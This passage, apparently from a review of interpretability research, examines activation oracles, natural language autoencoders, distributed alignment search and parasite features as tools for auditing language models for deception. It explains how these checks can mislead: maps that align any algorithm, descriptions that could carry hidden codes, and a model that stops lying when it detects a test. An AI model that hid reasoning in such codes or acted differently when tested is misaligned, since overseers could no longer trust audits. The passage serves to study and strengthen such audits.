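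They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from one layer's activations, and gave the reconstruction to ordinary Llama. Llama got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for the model that read the activations. So reconstructing the text would be enough to explain success on those questions.

Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and training only the model under study on these facts. The describing model identified a person's country correctly 72% of the time when it matched what the name suggested, but only 3% of the time when they shuffled the facts so that names were no longer a clue. It got none right when the countries and foods were also invented.

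They also reversed the arrangement and trained only the describing model on the invented facts. A faithful description of the other model's activations should then have contained none of these facts, but the describing model still gave the invented favourite food 45% of the time. It had evidently decoded the name from the activations and added the food from its own training.

The failures are slightly less damning than they look, because the activations may hardly have contained the facts, at least in a simple form. In a related test where each question had at most ten possible answers, a linear probe on the activations got only 18% to 38% right, depending on the question. The reversed test doesn't have this problem, since the describing model gave answers that could not have come from the other model.

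In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to train and test oracles in ways that make reconstructing the text less useful. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had a language model write questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle gets activations only from the first part, and it can do well if those activations reveal where the reasoning is going.

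The evidence is encouraging but modest. In one test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An earlier oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was better than the model under study scored when it read the full text. The oracle scored only 1.26 with the last token alone. Bauer and colleagues also report that extra training on narrow tasks never made their oracles outperform a simple linear probe.

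Oracles still often produce made-up details. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that recur. In the secret-word game, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. The experimenters could check that this filter worked because they knew the secret word. An auditor looking for an unknown plan can't make that check, and an oracle that fills gaps from its own training might give the same made-up answer each time.

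In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together to reconstruct activations, without needing questions or answers. The first model turns an activation into a description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. Anthropic's introduction to the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains that researchers can't check the description directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

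This requirement excludes descriptions vague enough to fit any activation, because the second model could not tell from them which activation to produce. It doesn't by itself exclude a description that repeats the prompt. The second model is another copy of Claude, so it may be able to rebuild much of the activation by reading the same text. Training for reconstruction also doesn't require the words to carry information through their ordinary meaning, so the two models could come to use a turn of phrase or the order of a list as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative during training. A researcher could test for a code by rewording a description without changing its meaning and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse. She could test for repetition by giving the second model the prompt instead of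 the description and seeing whether it reconstructs the activation just as well.

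## Aligning an algorithm with a network

Showing that a network runs an algorithm is harder than training a probe or labeling a feature, because the researcher must also predict what the network will output if its activations are changed partway through a run. She can test these predictions with interventions, which seems to meet Chalmers's demands that a mapping cover runs that didn't happen and give each variable its own part of the network. But if any mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers will pass the test. In experiments, some algorithms have passed even on networks that had learned nothing.

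### Matching interventions

Researchers treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others, and an intervention overrides a rule, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, explain what it takes for an algorithm to abstract a network. We need a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a way of pairing interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm, such that paired interventions have matching effects. In a notation close to that of Geiger and colleagues:

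τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. If we apply i to the network, run it to completion and translate the result, we should get what the algorithm gives under ω(i).

Researchers use several closely related versions of this definition, and Lorenz and Tull note that researchers haven't agreed on when to use each one. In the strictest version Lorenz and Tull propose, each step of the algorithm must individually match a part of the network. They leave open how many of the usual examples would meet this requirement.

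The standard test case comes from psychology. In a task that David Premack introduced in 1983, a participant sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that solves the task with XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ:

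B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the answer C is 0. If we set B₂ to 1, C becomes 1. A network that runs this circuit should therefore contain something we can change to get the same effect.

Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that aligns with the algorithm. One hidden unit holds A₁ − A₂ and another holds A₂ − A₁, with negative values set to zero. The two units are equal only if A₁ and A₂ are equal, so together they represent B₁. Another two units do the same for the second pair. On our input, the four units hold (0, 0, 0, 1). If we copy in the last two values from a run in which A₃ and A₄ were equal, the four units hold (0, 0, 0, 0) and the network's answer changes from no to yes, as it should.

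When every variable has its own set of units like this, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. In a network trained on Premack's task, researchers found no such sets of units, and they found the circuit only after rotating the activation space.

### A circuit that stores the answer

A rotation re-expresses a system's state in new variables without losing information. Geiger and colleagues call any such one-to-one change of variables a translation, and they show how much a translation can do using a second circuit with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair of inputs is equal. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the circuit outputs D₂.

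No variable here records whether the second pair is equal. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the circuit stores D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. But we can still recover the missing fact:

B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂) = XNOR(1, 0) = 0

This works on every input, because XNOR(p, XNOR(p, q)) equals q. If we also let B₁ = D₁, each combination of stored values corresponds to exactly one combination of values in the original circuit.

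| D₁ | D₂ (printed answer) | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we only wanted to read off B₂, the translation would be a small probe that does some of the calculation. It also has to work for interventions, and it does. Suppose we change B₁ from 1 to 0 on our input and leave B₂ at 0. The original circuit would then output XNOR(0, 0) = 1. In the table, this change corresponds to moving the second circuit from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which makes it output 1 as well.

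However, we had to overwrite D₂, the final answer, to make this change. If we had changed only D₁, the circuit would still have output 0, because nothing in it uses D₁. So the second circuit doesn't use the fact that the first pair is equal, yet the translated variable B₁ controls its output perfectly. To hold B₁ at 0 for all inputs, we would even have to replace the rule for D₂ with one that computes whether A₃ and A₄ differ.

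Many people would deny that the second circuit really runs the first circuit's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues understand this reaction, and they define running an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations. A researcher who permits only rotations may get a different result from one who permits any translation.

### Training the map

For a neural network, the translation is the alignment map φ, which gives a layer's activations h as many new coordinates as there are units. An interchange intervention then copies only one variable's coordinates, from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into activations:

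h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search finds φ by training. To test whether a 16-unit layer runs the XNOR circuit, a researcher decides before training which coordinates stand for which variable, for example the first eight for B₁ and the other eight for B₂.

She then collects examples, each with a base, a source and the answer the algorithm would give. If the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source is (0, 1, 1, 1) and she swaps B₂, the base contributes B₁ = 1 and the source contributes B₂ = 1, so the correct answer is 1. This example is demanding because the answer to each input by itself is 0, so she can't get 1 by copying either answer.

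She runs the network on both inputs, applies φ to both sets of activations, copies the eight coordinates for B₂, applies φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish. Gradient descent then adjusts φ to make the correct answer more probable, while the network's own weights stay as they were. Over all the examples, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₙ | base n, intervention n)

where yₙ is the algorithm's answer to example n. Finally, she repeats the procedure on new examples without adjusting φ. The share of correct answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

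She never directly checks what the eight coordinates hold. Sutter and colleagues observe that the method relies almost entirely on the network's final output, and that researchers take a low loss as sufficient evidence for the algorithm. φ has to find the coordinates in which the network stores a variable, and its inverse has to turn each new mixture of coordinates into activations. If φ is flexible enough, it can do the second task so well that the first hardly matters, as when we overwrote the answer in the second circuit.

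Sutter and colleagues compare three types of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable must have its own units. A linear map multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space. For non-linear maps they use a reversible network, which splits the vector into two halves, adds a function of one half to the other, and then does the same in the opposite direction. Subtracting the same amount undoes each addition, so the map is one-to-one no matter how complicated the functions are.

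### A map for every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that if φ can be any one-to-one function, some φ gives the right result for every interchange intervention. They consider only interventions that insert values the system could reach from some input, the kind researchers normally use.

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text qualifies, because a prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
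- Every layer is injective, so different inputs always give different activations. The paper includes a proof that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have this property with probability 1 before training, if we ignore rounding.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations would make the network give that answer outright, without a tie. In theory a language model with a large vocabulary could violate this, though it seems to hold in practice.
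- The algorithm fits in the network. We can give each variable a unit of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, and still have at least one unit left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm to every input.

The last assumption makes the theorem much narrower than the claim about Searle's wall, which had no inputs or outputs to match. The theorem implies that a network that plays chess runs every chess program that would make the same moves, as long as the program fits. It does not imply that a network trained to translate French is running a chess program. The theorem thus resembles Putnam's more limited conclusion that a system realizes every automaton with the same inputs and outputs.

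The theorem is stronger than Putnam's result in another way. Putnam matched whole states of a system to whole states of an automaton. The theorem gives each variable its own coordinates, and the match still holds when we change one variable and leave the others alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe it as an even stronger triviality argument than the original ones. The restriction to equal behaviour is little help to an auditor, because an honest program and a deceptive one can print the same answers, and the theorem then covers both.

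### The proof with four inputs

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. We can follow it using the lying program as the algorithm and the toy network, which prints "yes" if its second hidden unit is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. To keep one coordinate spare, we match only the variable D, which records whether the draft agrees with the file. We let the program read the answer on file directly from its input.

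We first define φ on the hidden vectors that the four inputs produce. We number the inputs and let φ send the vector for input 1 to (1, 1), the vector for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate represents D and the second is spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first determines the value of D, which is "honest" for inputs 1 and 4 and "deceptive" for inputs 2 and 3. The same construction works for a countably infinite set of inputs, because there are enough real numbers to give each input its own code.

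If we take input 1 as the base and copy D from input 2, the new coordinates are (2, 1), a combination that no input produces. We still know from the spare coordinate that the base was input 1, where the file says "no", and from the first coordinate that D is "deceptive", so the program would print "yes". Nothing yet determines which hidden vector (2, 1) should map to, so we choose one that makes the network print "yes", such as (1.2, 0.7).

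There are 12 such mixtures. In the table, the first number in each new vector encodes the base and the source. The second is 0.7 if the program prints "yes" and 0.1 if it prints "no".

| Base input | D from input 1 (honest) | D from input 2 (deceptive) | D from input 3 (deceptive) | D from input 4 (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: file no, draft no | (0.5, 0.2) no | (1.2, 0.7) yes | (1.3, 0.7) yes | (1.4, 0.1) no |
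| 2: file no, draft yes | (2.1, 0.1) no | (0.2, 0.8) yes | (2.3, 0.7) yes | (2.4, 0.1) no |
| 3: file yes, draft no | (3.1, 0.7) yes | (3.2, 0.1) no | (0.9, 0.3) no | (3.4, 0.7) yes |
| 4: file yes, draft yes | (4.1, 0.7) yes | (4.2, 0.1) no | (4.3, 0.1) no | (0.6, 0.9) yes |

The network gives the program's answer in all 16 cases, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But we, not the network, computed the 12 new answers and wrote them into the second unit, much as we wrote "odd" and "even" beside the lists in Chalmers's device.

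The general proof uses the same construction more carefully. Each new mixture needs its own hidden vector because φ must be one-to-one. The assumption about reachable outputs guarantees at least one suitable vector for every answer. Small enough changes to that vector don't change the answer, so the region around it contains as many suitable vectors as we need. If the algorithm has variables in later layers, the spare coordinates carry forward the information we need about the earlier variables, and injective layers preserve it. The last step extends φ to the activations that never occur.

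We could repeat this for any other program that prints the draft, but not for one that prints the answer on file. The four diagonal entries of the table involve no real change, so they must be the vectors that the inputs actually produce. On input 2 the network prints "yes" while the answer on file is "no", and no choice of φ can change that.

The proof also avoids the obstacle that Chalmers relied on, the runaway growth of the records that each part has to keep. A single real number can hold any of these records because it has unlimited digits. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each activation, so real networks don't meet the assumptions exactly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training could find φ. Only experiments can show whether the problem arises in practice.

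### Small networks

Sutter and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Premack's task, representing each of the four objects as a list of four numbers. They trained a perceptron, a plain network in which each layer feeds into the next, with three hidden layers of 16 units each. It answered more than 99% of the questions correctly. They then tried to align it with three algorithms.

The first algorithm was the XNOR circuit, which computes both equalities and compares them. The second had a variable only for whether the first pair is equal, and computed everything else in one step. The third copied the first object into a variable and computed the answer from that copy and the other three objects. All three give the same answers, so if the theorem's other assumptions hold, a suitable φ exists for each.

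The identity map generally gave the lowest accuracy. When φ was a ten-layer reversible network, the XNOR circuit and the algorithm with one equality both reached nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. With linear maps, both were markedly less accurate in the third layer. The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

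They also applied the method to an untrained perceptron with random weights. The XNOR circuit reached over 80% in the best of five runs with the most complex map. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task. But every example in the test includes an interchange, so φ⁻¹ can turn the mixed coordinates into activations from which even a random network happens to give the right answer. As training went on, simpler maps became good enough.

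An untrained network shows only that the method can find an algorithm where there is none. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm was there, because they had put it there. The task had six objects, and the answer was true if

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm computes the two brackets and joins them with "or". The other computes whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the remaining pairs is equal, then joins the results with "and". The algorithms are equivalent by the distributive law. The experimenters trained a network to hold the two brackets in separate groups of 12 units in its second layer, so that copying those units had exactly the effects that the first algorithm requires. They then froze the network and tested both algorithms.

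With a non-linear φ, the second algorithm scored almost as well as the one the network had been trained to run. In another network, trained on the second algorithm, both algorithms scored perfectly. The identity and linear maps did separate the two algorithms in the trained layer, where the wrong one reached only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. The non-linear result is the most troubling of those on small networks, because a researcher with only those scores could not have told which algorithm the network was running.

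### Language models

The other main experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task, called indirect object identification, was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In the example the order is ABBA, so the algorithm prints the first name. If we change the variable to ABAB, it prints the second.

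Sutter and colleagues intervened on the middle layer and assigned half of its coordinates to the variable. With a non-linear φ, they reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but the researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smaller models after full training, though less accurately than before training. They tentatively suggest that accuracy fell because small models' activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for φ to extract the information it needs.

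So a model may score well on a test of how it does a task even if it can't do the task. Accuracy on this test also didn't show when the largest model learned the task. The model began to succeed only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect test accuracy from the start of training onward. Maps with one or two layers reached similar accuracy later in training.

The untrained model aligned only when the names in the test had also appeared in the training examples. One of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random start, did not align under any φ that Sutter and colleagues trained. They attribute this failure to poor training of the map, and they had not tuned that training thoroughly.

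Training φ could also give misleading results if it was stopped too early. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the algorithm didn't fit. Auditors should therefore be as careful in interpreting a failed search as a successful one.

Simpler maps work better on trained networks than on untrained ones, so a researcher might try to solve the problem by reporting how complex the map φ had to be. She would then have to decide how much accuracy is worth how much complexity. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide this once we give up the assumption that networks store information linearly. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice, and control tasks and description length only partly helped.

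### Why one algorithm stayed at 50%

The algorithm that copies the first object is an awkward case for the theorem, because the trained perceptron solves the task and φ should exist. Sutter and colleagues therefore looked for an assumption that might have failed, and the most likely one was injectivity. Once the network has compared the first two objects, the task no longer requires information about the objects themselves, so the network might have discarded it.

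It had not discarded them completely. In samples of 1.28 million inputs, repeated with ten random seeds, no two inputs gave the same activations. But the network had mapped many inputs to activations that were close together. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs with the same two equalities were about half as far apart as the closest pairs with different ones. By the third hidden layer, they were about 1/45 as far apart. To swap the first object, φ would have to distinguish nearly identical activations.

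When the experimenters trained φ on their usual 1.28 million examples, its accuracy never exceeded 55%, even on those examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, it got over 99% of them right. They conclude that the information is present, but that their reversible network is too small to fit the complicated function from the proof.

Geiger and colleagues expect the maps that the theorem guarantees to be complex and contrived, and they find it striking that these maps were so hard to find even for people who knew they existed. As an example, they mention that reversible networks with many layers could not learn such maps. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of reversible network aligned the XNOR circuit almost perfectly with the trained perceptron and fairly well with a random one.

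The two explanations are compatible, since a map that separates a million nearly identical vectors is both contrived and too large for a small network to learn. But they suggest different expectations about larger maps. If size was the only obstacle, accuracy should rise as the reversible network grows, and the 50% result is little evidence of what the perceptron does. If the failure reflects how different the algorithm is from what the perceptron computes, it is a useful warning against attributing the algorithm to the perceptron. The test with 1,000 examples doesn't show whether size was the only obstacle, because φ could have memorised that many yes-or-no answers without finding the first object.

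## Whether linear mappings escape the problem

The maps that aligned an algorithm with an untrained language model were non-linear, but most researchers allow only rotations, or sometimes any invertible linear map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix. They usually justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents) of activation space.

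Requiring the map to be linear does rule out some interpretations. For example, the toy network does not run the lying program under any linear map. In the first input, the file and the draft are both "no" and the second hidden unit holds 0.2. If we copy the variable D from either of the two "deceptive" inputs, the program prints "yes", so that unit must rise by more than 0.3. If we copy D from the fourth input, which is "honest", the program still prints "no", so the unit can rise by at most 0.3.

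With a linear map, the rise is a fixed weighted sum of the differences between the source's activations and the base's. The four hidden vectors form a parallelogram, so the differences for the fourth input equal the sum of those for the second and third. The fourth input must therefore raise the unit by more than 0.6, so the network prints "yes" when it should print "no".

This proof works because the toy network has four inputs and only two hidden units. Some layers of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, have 3,072 units. If 3,000 prompts give linearly independent activations (none is a weighted sum of the others), then whatever yes-or-no labels we give those prompts, some linear probe will reproduce them. So a good fit to the training examples means little, even if the map is linear.

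### Why researchers expect directions

The main argument for linear maps is that the parts of a language model read their input through linear operations. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another, first rescale the vector and then multiply it by a matrix. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that the rescaling is nearly the same for all inputs in a trained model, so the step is approximately linear. If a feature lies along a direction, a later part can read it in a single step.

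Directions are convenient for the network, but it doesn't have to use them. The model also applies non-linear functions, so several layers together can decode information that a single matrix can't. Sutter and colleagues point out that because networks compute non-linear functions, we have no reason to assume in advance that they store information linearly.

Experiments on Pythia-410M give some evidence that linear maps escape the problem. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, but a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own and was nearly perfect only once training was complete. We would expect this if the linear map depended on something the model had learned.

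Sutter and colleagues say they find this intuitively persuasive but can't formalize it. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task. If a method assumes that features are linear, we can't easily use it to test that assumption. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where a researcher has reason to think the particular feature is linear.

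### Features that are not single directions

A linear map may miss variables that a network really has. How serious this is depends on whether we require a feature to be a single direction or allow it to span a larger subspace.

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Along any one direction, the values rise for part of the week and fall for the rest, so no direction represents "one day later" as a constant step. But the circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can align with two coordinates. Replacing both coordinates with their values from another input changes the day to that input's day. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not to the claim that features occupy linear subspaces.

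Linear maps have more trouble with a code that packs two variables into one direction. Suppose one activation stores the digits 3 and 7 as the number 37, and we want to replace the 3 with the 5 from 52 to get 57. A linear map on a single activation can copy all of 52 or none of it. Later layers might still separate the digits in a few non-linear steps. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would then report that the network lacked a variable it was using.

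In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) think there is growing evidence that models use representations too complex for the linear hypothesis. They cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who report that recurrent networks learn to store sequences non-linearly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who argue that language models add numbers using trigonometry. These findings don't all count equally against linear maps, because a rotation can handle some curved codes, such as the circle.

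Whether a code looks linear also depends on which property we try to decode. In the toy network, a linear probe can read either the answer on file or the draft, but not the property "deceptive". Two researchers could study the same layer and disagree about whether its code is linear only because they chose different properties.

Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but in an earlier benchmark, rotations failed to find a variable in the model for carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The model may not carry, or it may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A slightly more flexible linear map does find a variable that behaves like a carry, but the same experiments give good reason to doubt that the model uses it.

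### A swap that creates its own pathway

Even a single direction can pass an intervention test for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input x, the hidden units hold (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network outputs x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

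To swap along a direction v of length 1, we use

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output changes to 5, as it should. Now let v point halfway between the first two units. The source and base differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the swap adds 2 to each. The hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

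So this swap works as well as the genuine one. The first unit carried the information about the source and the second influenced the output, although the network has no connection from the first to the second.

They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using a name-completion task like the one in the Pythia experiments. Earlier researchers had worked out much of how the model picks the right name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to choose the other name. Layer 8 also contains a block of 3,072 units that seemed to contribute very little.

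Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in this block, and another in the residual stream, that would transfer the signal from one sentence to another. They measured how much each transfer reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger reduction means the model favours the wrong name on average.

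| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The null part of a direction is the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero. The block's 3,072 activations pass through a matrix that produces only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later computation. When Makelov and colleagues removed the null part, the block's direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it.

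It is also odd that swapping the whole block doesn't reduce the preference at all, while swapping one direction in it removes almost half. The block might contain two real pathways that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues admit this possibility but find it implausible, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in every block between two parts of a model that communicate a feature.

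### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these swaps are illusions. They argue first that genuine directions also fail the null-part check. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing its null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along that remainder, the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so 20% of the effect is left.

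This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction using a vector of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the hidden vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so none of the effect is lost. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss.

The check still doesn't help in this network, because the misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, more than the genuine direction does. The network has a single output, so only one direction in the hidden layer can affect the result. Removing the null part of any other direction leaves either that one or nothing. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can fail, although their calculation doesn't show it under the original definition.

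More generally, they argue that activations vary with the inputs, and some of this variation will be in dimensions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful representation may have a null part. Makelov and colleagues also accept that the distinction between genuine and misleading directions is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange their roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

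Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the block changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. In their own work on another model, they regularly see accuracies around 85%, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to one signal. A component that consistently removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone, and three such components together would change it reliably.

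The comparison with the whole block seems harder to dismiss than the null-part check because it doesn't require dividing the direction into parts. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. They may be right, but their claim is about what the model would do if someone altered it in a particular way, and an auditor usually wants to know what it does when nobody alters it. The two sides may not be far apart, since Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

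### How gender can seem to control a verb

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, which they call a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates inputs by some property to an unrelated direction that steers the output, and it doesn't depend on null parts.

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that uses English verbs correctly, so it continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They then add a unit that holds −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Nothing in the model reads this unit, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The model also has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

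For example, suppose the model writes "are" if its value along the number direction is positive and "is" if it is negative. With the gender unit's value first, the man's sentence might give (−1, −0.6) and the woman's (1, −0.6). We use the man's sentence as the base and the woman's as the source, and swap along the direction at 45 degrees to both the gender and number directions. The sentences differ by 2 in gender and 0 in number, so the swap adds 1 to each of the base's values. The result is (0, 0.4), and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". Gender seems to control the verb, even though the model never uses the gender unit.

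A rotation is enough here only because the number value, −0.6, is close to zero. When a single coordinate is swapped, a rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can add at most half of the gender difference to the number value. If both sentences had a number value of −1.5, the swap would raise it to at most −0.5, and the verb would still be "is". Other linear maps can read from one direction and write to another, with any strength. Such a map could add the whole gender difference of 2 to the number value, giving 0.5 and "are".

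### When a linear map can find a parasite

More generally, let d be the unit vector that separates the inputs and s the unit vector that steers the output. Every input with the property must have d · h > δ, and every input without it must have d · h < −δ. The model gives one output whenever s · h > ε and the other whenever s · h < −ε. The vectors d and s must not be parallel.

A linear map can then push the activations along s by k times the difference between source and base along d, and we can choose k. Three more quantities determine whether a suitable k exists:

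- M is the largest size that s · h reaches on any input.
- G is the smallest distance between the size of s · h and the threshold ε.
- W is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same class.

If the source and base belong to different classes, they differ by more than 2δ along d. The push is certain to be large enough if 2δk is greater than M + ε. If they belong to the same class, the push is at most Wk, and it can't change the output if this is less than G. Both conditions can hold together when

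(M + ε) / 2δ < G / W

With M = 1.5, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.9, G = 1.4 and W = 0.2, any k between about 0.9 and 7 works. The inequality does not show whether the model ever uses d to influence s.

With a rotation, k can't be chosen freely, so the conditions are stricter. The separation δ must be greater than M + ε, and inputs of the same class must not differ too much along d and s together. The example fails the first condition because δ is 0.9 and M + ε is 1.6.

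Sutter, Yao and colleagues present this as a proof that the network implements the combined algorithm, but the proof also seems to require that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's. If we swap activations between two sentences about women, the model still writes "is", while the algorithm that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects gives "are". The gender algorithm passes only some of the tests needed for a complete match. An algorithm for addition doesn't have this problem, because the model already gives the right sums.

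### Verbs, reviews and sums

They tested both kinds of map on real language models, without adding any units. With the rotations, they swapped one coordinate. The more flexible map, called rotation+linear, rotates the activations and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. Here they again swapped one coordinate, chosen from those two. This map has only slightly more freedom than a rotation.

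For the agreement task, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs, trying to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. Their score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap shifts the odds toward the target verb form. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best layer scored 2.03 with a rotation and 2.83 with the more flexible rotation+linear map, which correspond to factors of about 8 and 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did just as well as the more flexible map, scoring 2.53 compared with 2.46.

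These scores measure shifts in probability, not whether the model writes a different verb. If a model assigns "is" a hundred times the probability of "are", a shift by a factor of 17 toward "are" still leaves "is" more likely. But the scores show that a rotation can give a researcher evidence of a connection that no competent English speaker would expect.

Another test used short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The experimenters trained a rotation+linear map on Llama 3.1 8B to make the subject's topic control the sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On test sentences with new nouns and adjectives, the swap increased the likelihood of the target sentiment relative to the other by a factor of 37. The map therefore generalised to new words, even though the model should judge a review by its adjectives.

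The addition task is the most worrying of these, because a researcher might reasonably believe the result. The experimenters tried to align a carry variable, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If we copy the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations could not produce this effect consistently in Llama 3.1 8B, but rotation+linear maps could.

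They then trained maps that used the same information to make the carry add or subtract each whole number from 1 to 9. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. Nobody thinks that Llama adds 7 when it carries, so the success of the map that adds 10 is poor evidence that Llama carries by adding 10.

### Telling a parasite from a real feature

Trying absurd alternatives is the easiest of these checks to adapt to other cases. It is similar to testing probes with random labels, except that the inputs keep their real property and only its supposed effect is absurd. Suppose an auditor trains a map and finds that copying the property "this is a test" from one prompt to another makes a model stop lying. She could try to train the same kind of map so that copying the property makes the model answer in French. If this works equally well, her original result is weak evidence about why the model lies.

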